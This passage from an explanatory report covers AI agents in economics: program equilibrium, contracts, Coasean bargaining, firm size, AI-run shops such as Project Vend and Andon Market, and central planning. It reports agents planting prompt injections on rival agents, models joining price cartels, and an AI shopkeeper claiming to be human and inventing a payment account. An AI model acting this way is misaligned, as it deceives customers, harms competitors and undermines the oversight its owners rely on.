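Entrants chose their own wording, so the warm instructions may have been better in other ways too. The tournament is still better evidence than Project Deal on whether instructions matter, because it included far more negotiations. Agents in the tournament could also gain from *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions for the other side's agent. Some businesses used it in Magentic Marketplace.

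### Programs that read each other's code

People can't prove that they mean their promises to cooperate, but the owner of a program can at least show its code to the other side.

Suppose two record collectors, A and B, who will never deal with each other again, agree to swap records by post. Each record is worth $10 to its owner and $20 to the other collector. Each collector must decide whether to send their record before knowing whether the other has. The table shows the value of what A ends up with, then B.

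| | B sends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | $20, $20 | $0, $30 |
| A keeps | $30, $0 | $10, $10 |

Each collector is $10 better off keeping the record, whatever the other does. So both keep their records, and each ends up with $10 instead of $20. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The kiosks in the last section could avoid a similar outcome by retaliating the next day, but the collectors won't deal with each other again.

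Hadfield and Koh describe a solution by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A collector could submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, send the record. Otherwise, keep it." If both collectors submit it, they trade records. A collector who submits anything else doesn't receive the other's record and ends up with $10 at most. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. The trade doesn't depend on a court or on future dealings. But two programs that always keep their records are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

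The same method could save the bicycle sale. A program could split the gain equally with a copy of itself and insist on $60 against any other program, leaving it at most $40. But readable code would also make Schelling's stubborn agent more effective, since the buyer could check that the $360 minimum was real.

These methods are hard to use with language models. The test for an exact copy fails if one program has an extra space. A more useful program would predict what the other will do, but even a large model's developers can't read that from its hundreds of billions of numbers. Two agents that run on the same model aren't exact copies, because they have different owners, instructions and saved notes. To prove how her agent will behave, an owner would have to reveal its instructions, perhaps including the lowest price she would accept, and show that the published version is the one running.

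Researchers have also studied agents that predict each other by simulation. These agents don't need identical code, but if each simulates the other, the simulations could go on forever unless one agent eventually acts without running another simulation.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

The collectors could also sign a contract, which wouldn't require either of them to read any code. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies AI agents that learn by trial and error and can agree to transfer rewards to one another. Its main example has the same structure as the collectors' problem. Suppose the contract requires a collector who keeps a record while the other sends one to pay the other $15. Each collector then earns more by sending, whatever the other does. Sending earns $20 instead of $15 if the other sends, and $15 instead of $10 if the other keeps.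 Both would sign, because each expects $20 with the contract and $10 without it.

The researchers proved more generally that if one agent proposes a contract that can depend on everything that happens, and any other agent can refuse it, self-interested agents end up with the highest possible total reward. In one of their simulations, agents ate apples that grew only when a nearby river was clean, but earned nothing for cleaning it. A contract let the others pay an agent for each piece of rubbish it removed. In another simulation, an ambulance paid the cars ahead to let it through. The agents usually earned much more in total with contracts than without them.

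The gain may go entirely to the agent that proposes the contract. One collector could demand a signing fee of $9.99, which would leave the other a cent better off than with no deal. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the proof no longer holds and the total reward may fall. Agents in the simulations couldn't break their contracts, because the software transferred the rewards automatically. Real collectors would need someone to establish who kept a record and to collect the $15, as the section on liability discusses.

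### Private deals over noise and pollution

Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, private deals could settle disputes that governments now settle with rules. Suppose a workshop earns $300 a month by running a machine at night, and the noise does $200 of harm to a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the workshop can pay him $250 to put up with the noise. If the workshop has a right to make noise, he would offer at most $200 to stop it, and the workshop would refuse. The machine runs either way, and the legal right affects only whether the neighbour is paid. If the noise did $400 of harm, the machine would stop either way. But if lawyers cost $150, the $250 deal isn't worth making, because it would leave the two of them only $100 better off in total.

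Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines what people might do as a result. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the street, and each truck's agent would pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices to clear the road. A developer could pay homeowners to accept an ugly building instead of lobbying the council.

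Easier negotiation doesn't make people honest, though. Suppose the workshop knows only that the noise does either $50 or $250 worth of harm, with equal probability, and can make one offer. An offer of $250 always succeeds and leaves it $50. An offer of $50 leaves it $250 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of $125. So it offers $50, and half the time it loses a deal that would have benefited both sides. Better agents might not help, because a loyal agent that knows its owner's true losses has good reason to exaggerate them. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, expects the same problem inside firms, where workers may hide from a purchasing agent how much a new part would raise their productivity.

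When there are many neighbours, any one of them can hold out for more. Krier suggests that homeowners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment she would accept. The software then makes the developer a single offer, and everyone receives the same amount. Krier argues that an owner who exaggerates only risks losing the deal, but this depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose ten owners would each accept $10,000 and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. If everyone is paid the highest figure entered, an owner who enters $12,000 raises everyone's payment to $12,000, and the developer still agrees because the total is only $120,000. Owners would gain nothing by exaggerating if the developer had to name a price first, but he would then have the same reason as the workshop to offer too little.

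Krier's other remedy is to charge owners a percentage of the price they claim. At 1%, someone who demanded $10 million to accept the building would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing but also penalise a person who really does value her home that much. Somebody would also need the power to collect the charge, so the arrangement would no longer be purely voluntary.

Unequal wealth is a problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose diesel fumes harm health equally on two streets, but residents of the poorer street accept $1 per truck because they need the money, while residents of the richer one ask for $10. The trucks will use the poorer street. Krier acknowledges this problem and says that who starts with which rights is a political choice. The essay proposes public funding for poorer people's agents, and equal votes instead of payments for matters such as a neighbourhood's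 character. But people would probably disagree about which disputes to settle by vote and which by payment.

A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog objected that such a system might still favour the rich, because they would have better agents. Krier expects agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because, unlike a stranger's better phone, the other side's better negotiator can cost you money. In Project Deal, the weaker model came from the same company and generation as the stronger one, and its users still got worse prices. Cheaper agents will help only if the gap between agents also narrows. Public funding might narrow it if it paid for agents as good as those companies use.

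Agents could also write agreements that people can't check. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than anyone could understand, and whether the signer should be liable for it. A market in street access might need thousands of smaller agreements, and residents would have to trust that their agents had not sold something they cared about.

Krier expects people to start with smaller matters, such as an office thermostat or household chores. Private deals seem most promising there because few people are involved, they can check whether the others keep their word, and nobody loses much if the agents make a mistake. Krier would leave the most serious dangers to the state, because someone who plans to release a pathogen won't negotiate.

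## Firms run by AI agents, and how large firms become

If AI agents make contracts cheaper, a company may start buying services it now provides for itself. But agents may make a large company easier to run. Economists have used these effects to predict smaller firms and larger ones.

### Inside or outside the firm

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all. A furniture maker could sign a separate contract for every table it wants sanded and every delivery it needs, and leave prices to coordinate the rest. Coase's answer was that every use of a market has a cost. Organising work inside a firm has a cost too, because managers have to plan the work, check it and clear up misunderstandings, which becomes harder as the firm grows. So it pays a firm to do a job itself if

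*M* + *O* < *B* + *T*

Here *M* is the cost of doing the job with the firm's own staff and equipment, and *O* is the cost of organising it. *B* is an outside supplier's price, and *T* is the transaction cost of dealing with that supplier.

Suppose the furniture maker delivers 100 tables a month. Its own van and driver cost $5,000, plus $1,500 of managers' time. A haulier would charge only $4,700, because it can carry other firms' goods in the same van, but dealing with hauliers would cost another $2,000. The table shows the total cost before AI and in three invented cases.

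| | Own van | Haulier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6,500 | $6,700 | Own van |
| Organising costs fall 50%, transaction costs 20% | $5,750 | $6,300 | Own van |
| Organising costs fall 20%, transaction costs 50% | $6,200 | $5,700 | Haulier |
| Both fall 50% | $5,750 | $5,700 | Haulier |

The company switches to the haulier if transaction costs fall by over $200 more than organising costs do. This happens even if both costs halve, because transaction costs then fall by $1,000 and organising costs by $750, a difference of $250. If both costs disappeared, only *M* and *B* would matter, and the company would hire the haulier.

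### Why firms might shrink

Shahidi and colleagues point out that transaction costs consist largely of tasks that suit AI agents, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side complies. An agent could ask twenty hauliers for a quote before every delivery, which no manager has time to do. At the extreme, one person with a good table design could buy the sawing, varnishing and delivery from other firms and employ nobody.

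Even when AI agents make negotiation easy, firms still have some reasons to own things. Suppose a sawmill buys a $50,000 machine that can only cut table legs for one furniture maker. Once the mill has paid, the furniture maker can threaten to leave unless the mill lowers its price. The mill may foresee this and refuse to buy the machine. An AI agent could write a longer contract, but it still wouldn't cover every situation. If the furniture maker owns the machine, it has the *decision rights* (the authority to decide how the machine is used) in all the situations the contract doesn't mention. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed this explanation of ownership in 1986.

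### Why firms might grow

The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Something must therefore limit their growth, and Hadfield and Koh argue that many of the limits come from human nature. People communicate slowly, and most would rather not work, so they need supervision. They also have *tacit knowledge*, which they use but can't easily put into words or data. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can at least try to make them incapable of shirking.

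A company can also copy its agents. If an agent in a chain of 500 furniture shops learned how to clear unsold sofas, it could pass that on to all 500 shops, whereas a human manager could teach perhaps a few colleagues. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents' work produces training data, the data improves the agents, and the firm copies the improvement everywhere. The largest firm would then have the most data and the lowest costs, and would tend to grow further.

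This argument is weaker if firms rent their agents. When an AI company releases a better model, a shop with one branch can use it on the same day as a chain with 500. Copying favours the large firm only if it keeps its own data and trains its agents on it. (A model by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, which the next section explains, considers what happens to ownership when AI can make use of local knowledge.)

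Agents might also lead firms into unrelated industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which a firm is a bundle of capabilities, such as refrigerated transport or processing payments. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. AI makes it cheaper to keep unrelated capabilities in one organisation. Different industries may also start to value the same capabilities, for example because an agent trained for one kind of work is also good at another. As these trends continue, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that span many industries.

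A random network, which is much simpler than their model, shows how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities, and two are linked whenever the benefit of combining them exceeds the cost. The largest connected group typically contains about a dozen capabilities when they average half a link each, and about 580 when they average 1.5. The jump begins at around one link per capability, because a new link then often joins two groups that are already large. This example ignores the cost of running such a large group.

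Hadfield and Koh caution that large firms don't necessarily have market power. A company with 5% of sales in each of twenty industries is huge, but its customers can easily buy elsewhere. The prediction also depends on which of Coase's costs falls more. If firms could rent each other's capabilities as cheaply as combine them, they would have less reason to merge.

### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

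The case for larger firms assumes that AI agents need little supervision. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

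Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. After an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also briefly claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

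In the second phase, Claudius ran on the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could track customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, and compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets. Claudius needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the business the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges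 about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Correlated errors among agents therefore affect firms as well as markets, because a supervisor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it supervises.

Procedures worked better. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

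People still had to correct some of the agents' decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked a machine into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

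Anthropic thinks many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend to its customers. None of them involved shirking, so a firm may save the cost of making its agents work hard and still have to pay someone to stop them from being too generous.

### A simulated year of business

Simulations can help show how reliably an agent runs a business, because researchers can repeat the same month many times and with different models, which they can't do with a real shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending machine business before Project Vend tested an agent in a real office. In the simulation, the agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each task is easy, but a run involves more than 20 million tokens (pieces of text), and the agent has to keep its decisions consistent throughout. Results varied greatly between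 runs.

A second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 and describes the best models' results as a small fraction of that.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is about a sixth of the $63,000 estimated for the single-business test, but the ratio doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with a person, because the three models were competing with each other and the estimate isn't based on a human competitor's actual results. Money is also an incomplete measure of good management, since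 Opus 5 repeatedly joined price cartels in that series.

### The shop run by Luna

On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop sold candles, books, games, art prints and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders were more interested in finding out what an AI manager can and can't handle than in retail profits.

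| Task | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Commissioned painters and a builder | Signed the lease and did the building work |
| Hiring | Advertised, held about 20 interviews and chose two people | Acted as the legal employer and guaranteed their pay |
| Stock | Chose, ordered and priced it | Restocked the shelves |
| Sales | Took orders over a telephone in the shop | Greeted customers and directed them to the telephone |
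| Dismissal | Recommended it when asked | Raised the issue, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Luna made some odd mistakes early on. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, so the shop closed for three days, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*.

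After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. Revenue was about $20,000, roughly the same as Andon Labs' bill for the AI, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). High prices may have put customers off. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

The actual loss was probably larger than the missing $40,000, because Andon Labs presumably paid some costs separately. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, and the AI bill brings the total to $57,500. If the budget and revenue had covered all of that, only about $2,500 would have been left for stock, furniture and the wages of two full-time employees.

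The AI bill is more informative than the shop's losses, because many new shops lose money and there was no identical shop with a human manager to compare this one with. Luna cost about $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a full-time manager in San Francisco would cost. But the shop also needed time from Andon Labs' staff, and Coase's organising cost includes both the AI bill and that staff time.

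Luna was also slow to deal with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable, and Luna recommended dismissal. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had spent months before then giving warnings and arranging extra training, but etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning. The two reports may cover different employees or periods.

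Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. Workers might welcome a lenient manager, but Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the staff themselves attended to it, so Andon Labs had to intervene several times. Petersson also said more ruthless models had made more money in tests. If that holds in real shops, competition may push owners to use them.

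Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent, much like a chief executive, with other agents below it for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Dividing the work didn't prevent basic mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes an Andon Labs post saying that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see.

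Someone who has made a sandwich is unlikely to need a rule against canned tomatoes. The staff of both businesses supplied this kind of knowledge without being paid or credited for managing. One of Luna's clerks said he sometimes ignored requests to check the back room because nobody would be watching the shop. He felt almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

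### Agents inside ordinary firms

Most companies that use AI agents give them particular tasks and leave people in charge. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit did not rise.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. New systems cost money before they save any, and if every competitor adopts the same agents, customers may get the savings through lower prices. But some firms may have bought agents that don't help much. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and "scaling" may mean anything from one department to the whole company. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that there are no comparable worldwide data yet on which tasks firms have delegated to AI, so there is no good way to test whether firms that delegate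 more also grow faster or buy more from outside.

Anthropic reported much more delegation in September 2026. It said that it had about 30,000 agents running at once and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic makes and sells Claude, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The increase may well be real, but the 26% would be too high if those models overrate Claude's contribution. An AI company also has unusually good access to agents and to people who know how to use them, so its experience is weak evidence about firms in other industries, such as furniture making.

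### Managers who supervise agents

If agents take over routine decisions, managers will probably spend less time giving instructions and more time writing procedures and handling exceptions. Project Vend suggests that the procedures matter a great deal. There, a rule to check the supplier's price before making an offer helped more than a chief executive who demanded discipline.

Managers will also have to decide whether AI agents work with people or with each other. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may work best with other AI agents, partly because they can monitor each other at speeds people can't match. They might also find ways to cheat that people can't detect. A firm that puts agents into teams of their own could therefore work faster but find it harder to tell what they are doing.

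Much cooperation inside firms also depends on unwritten promises. A worker stays late on Tuesday because she expects her manager to let her leave early on Friday. Economists call this a *relational contract*, and it works because both sides value their future relationship. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms usually train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, which give an agent little reason to return a favour. Luna lost track of even a written policy, so a worker would be unwise to rely on its unwritten promises. The company may also replace the model. Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), while Stan describes it as built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

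### What directors still have to do

Andon Labs legally owns Andon Market through a subsidiary, and Luna owns nothing. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned the shop and had a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs, but those advisers can overrule or replace it at any time.

Company law generally separates running a business from overseeing it. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, every director must be a human being. The board can let others make the daily decisions, but it can't delegate its duty to oversee the company. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and to act on its warnings. Directors seldom lose such cases, because shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just poor judgement.

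An agent doesn't change this duty, but it does change how directors can fulfil it. They would need to know which decisions the agent can make alone, which ones need a person's approval, and who can stop it. Human executives also owe duties to the company and can lose their jobs or face a lawsuit if they breach them. An agent has no salary or savings to lose, so the responsibility falls back on the people who gave it authority. (A later section covers proposals to give agents legal personhood.)

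Andon Labs uses a program that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff to breaches. This is a sensible start for a shop, but the onion contract would probably have passed such a check because it broke a law that the instructions didn't mention. A second agent had also approved the contract. A board that relied on copies of one model both to run the business and to report on it could receive reassuring reports about an illegal deal.

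Detailed logs could give directors better information about an agent than they had about a human manager. But nobody can read the logs of 30,000 agents, so an AI system would have to select what directors see. Directors could test that selection by having people check a random sample of the decisions it left out.

Small companies may face these questions sooner than large ones. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent designed to run any company by itself, and opened a waiting list for a trial version. Pion can use a company's email, phone and bank account. An owner who gives it access to all three and stops checking its work would still be the company's director.

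## Whether AI makes central planning workable

Walmart's headquarters decides what thousands of shops will stock. If AI agents let companies plan on a larger scale, perhaps a government could plan a whole economy. Under *central planning*, one authority decides what factories make and which materials they get. Economists were arguing about whether this could work before useful computers existed, and AI has revived the argument.

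### The dispute before computers

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Mises (1920) argued that a socialist state couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest. One of his examples was a new railway. Suppose one route needs 1,000 more tonnes of steel and another needs 100,000 more hours of work. If steel costs $800 a tonne and work costs $30 an hour, the extra steel costs $800,000 and the extra work $3 million, so the first route is cheaper. But a state that owns all the steel never buys or sells any, so steel has no market price and the planners can't compare the cost of the extra steel with that of the extra work.

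Mises accepted that people in such a state could still swap consumer goods, such as beer for soft drinks. He also accepted that an unchanging economy could manage without these calculations, because planners could repeat last year's decisions.

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the missing prices itself. It would raise the price of steel when factories ran short and lower it when steel piled up, much as a market does. Lange later thought computers would make this easy. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for Soviet planning, but the authorities thought it too expensive and never built it.

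Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the planners' main difficulty was gathering local knowledge, not arithmetic. A committee of experts might well have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is leaving half empty. Statistics leave much of this out because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices what he needs to know about everyone else.

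Hayek accepted that a planner with all the information could, in principle, work out what steel was worth in each of its uses, and so calculate the prices that Mises said were missing. Getting the knowledge to the planner is the harder problem, and AI might help with that.

### Who should own the café

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a mathematical model to examine what AI would change. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of two cafés in a chain. The three first agree who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully describe, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings. Each party receives only part of what its effort adds, so it has too little reason to make that effort. The best form of ownership is the one that most reduces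 this problem.

They divide the earnings using the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds when the parties join the business one at a time, taken over the six possible orders. A manager joins before headquarters in three of the orders, second after headquarters in one, and last in two. When she joins before headquarters, she adds only what she could earn alone, because the managers can't work together without headquarters.

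Two numbers describe the business. The gain from coordination, *L*, is how many times more effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, *a*, is the value of a manager's effort if she works alone, as a fraction of its value if she works with headquarters.

Suppose a manager's research into local tastes would add $600 to her café's earnings if she worked with headquarters and $300 if she worked alone, so *a* is 0.5. Suppose also that *L* is 3. The table shows the part of her reward that depends on who owns the cafés. She also gets a third of what her research adds to the whole chain, and that amount is the same whoever owns them.

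| | Each manager owns her café | Headquarters owns both cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge is tacit | $250 | $100 |
| Headquarters can own the knowledge too | $250 | $300 |

A manager who owns her café gets half of the $300 and a sixth of the $600, or $250. If headquarters owns it, she can't run it alone, so she loses $150. While local knowledge is tacit, she gets nothing in return, because headquarters can't use the second café without the other manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that local ownership is always better in this case, however large *L* is.

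If AI can record what the managers know, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the cafés and coordinate them. The manager's sixth is now a sixth of $1,800, or $300. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if *L*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *a*/2, which simplifies to

*L* > 1 + 3*a*

With *a* at 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. Above the threshold, central ownership must be better, because the managers' incentives improve and headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership may still be better below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

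The model assumes that a manager's effort is still worth something after headquarters has her knowledge. If headquarters could copy what she knew and then dismiss her, she would have little reason to learn it.

### How many cafés a headquarters can handle

A headquarters may have all the information and still be unable to use it. Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. The sufficient condition becomes

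*L* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and *a* at 0.5, the second part is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.6. The threshold then depends on *K*:

| Cafés that headquarters can handle (*K*) | Threshold for *L* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

When headquarters can handle only two cafés, coordination has to make effort more than eight times as valuable before the condition guarantees that central ownership is better. When it can handle all ten, an increase of just over 60% is enough. The threshold falls steeply partly because the model compares only two extremes, and under central ownership headquarters owns all ten cafés even if it can handle only two. A real chain could own two and franchise the rest, and could benefit from a much smaller gain.

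Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI both records local knowledge and raises *K*. A distant Walmart executive can now learn from sales data about surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which once only the local shopkeeper would have known. By September 2025, language models could process hundreds of pages at once, in some cases a couple of thousand, and look up more in databases.

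An agent that can read the records of ten cafés can't necessarily manage them, though. Luna, the AI shop manager in the last section, lost track of an attendance policy it had written. The *K* in the formula is the number of cafés that headquarters can coordinate well, which may be much smaller than the number whose records it can read.

### Why a large company isn't a planned economy

The model is about who should own assets within production, and it can't show that a government should own everything. It measures effort by the value that effort adds. The owner of a real café can calculate this value in dollars because other businesses also buy flour, coffee and floor space. Mises anticipated the comparison with large companies, pointing out that each branch of a big enterprise can work out its own profit only because an outside market supplies the prices. If one owner had every wheat field,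 mill and café, flour would have no outside price, and somebody would have to calculate the $600 in the example from scratch.

Trade between state enterprises wouldn't have satisfied Mises either. He thought a coal enterprise and an iron enterprise could form a real price only if each owned what it sold, and he didn't count such an arrangement as socialism.

So even if *L* were above the threshold in every industry, the model would give a reason to expect larger firms (the previous section gives others), not a national plan. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the model, Goldfarb also doubts that conclusions about Hayek and socialism follow from it.

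### Cookies, Walmart and the growth of chains

In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system was generating each shop's restocking orders, and central managers decided what each shop would sell.

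Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures for American retailing as a whole, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. Other research they cite found that firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

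This evidence fits the model's prediction of larger firms with less local authority, but nearly all of it predates AI agents. It shows what ordinary software and satellite links could do, and agents may or may not continue the trend. Large chains also have other advantages, such as lower prices from suppliers. Neither Mrs. Fields nor Walmart replaced the market around it, since both bought from independent suppliers and had customers who could shop elsewhere.

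### Decisions that might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI wouldn't centralise everything. Systems trained on past data can fail in rare cases, which people often handle better after seeing only one or two examples. Messages take time, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines would still be incomplete, so a local agent might need the authority to deal with a surprise. The law may require a human doctor or pilot, and many people would want a human judge even if the law didn't.

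They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That seems plausible for rare cases, but not for sentencing by a judge, because a defendant who wants a human to sentence her may not care whether an AI would be more accurate.

Some critics dispute an earlier assumption in the model, that AI can record tacit knowledge at all. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, distinguishes data that a planner can hold, such as incomes and credit scores, from knowledge that people have only in a particular situation and may be unable to state. DBx (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Thinking Machines, itself an AI company, makes this argument, citing Hayek and calling productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting".

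Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower. She notices his posture and the rhythm of his speech but couldn't list all the cues. A recording could still miss the cue that mattered, because somebody has to choose what to record.

This objection fails if AI can learn such skills. The essay acknowledges that AI has already learned to drive, which used to be a standard example of tacit knowledge, but argues that understanding people is a different kind of task because driving mostly requires seeing and moving. That may be right, but progress in AI could prove it wrong, so the case against planning needs a firmer argument.

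### When headquarters' knowledge moves outwards

Goldfarb accepts that AI may transfer tacit knowledge but thinks the knowledge could move from the center to local owners instead. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains. The franchise manual often already covers the local decisions. A café owner whose AI agent could forecast demand and manage stock as well as the franchisor does might not need the franchisor.

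In the model, this would raise *a*. Suppose there are ten cafés, headquarters can handle all of them, and *L* is 2. With *a* at 0.5, the threshold is 1.6, which is below *L*, so central ownership is better. If AI raises *a* to 0.9, the threshold rises to 2.1, and the condition no longer guarantees that central ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre, but they expect coordination to favour the centre when the cafés depend heavily on each other.

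Goldfarb's objection works only if AI can record tacit knowledge, and it is weakest on access to data. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. But using a chatbot doesn't give a café owner the franchisor's sales data or supplier terms, which the franchisor has good reason to keep private.

Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company run by one person. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see it as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. Which reading is right probably depends on how many such companies there are.

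### Agents that bid for electricity

AI agents could also use local knowledge without sending it to a central planner. The economist Lynne Kiesling describes this possibility on her blog, Knowledge Problem, where she summarises a 2026 paper she wrote with the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin. They study local electricity markets in which cars, batteries and thermostats bid for power according to their owners' settings, then adjust to the market price. A family that wants its car charged by six does not have to tell anyone outside the house why.

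Some argue that AI moves Hayek's problem into the relationship between a person and her agent, which still has to learn what she wants. If AI could record tacit knowledge perfectly, much of this difficulty would disappear, but a planner would still have to get the information from the agents. Agents loyal to their users have a reason to exaggerate to the planner, as they do when they bargain.
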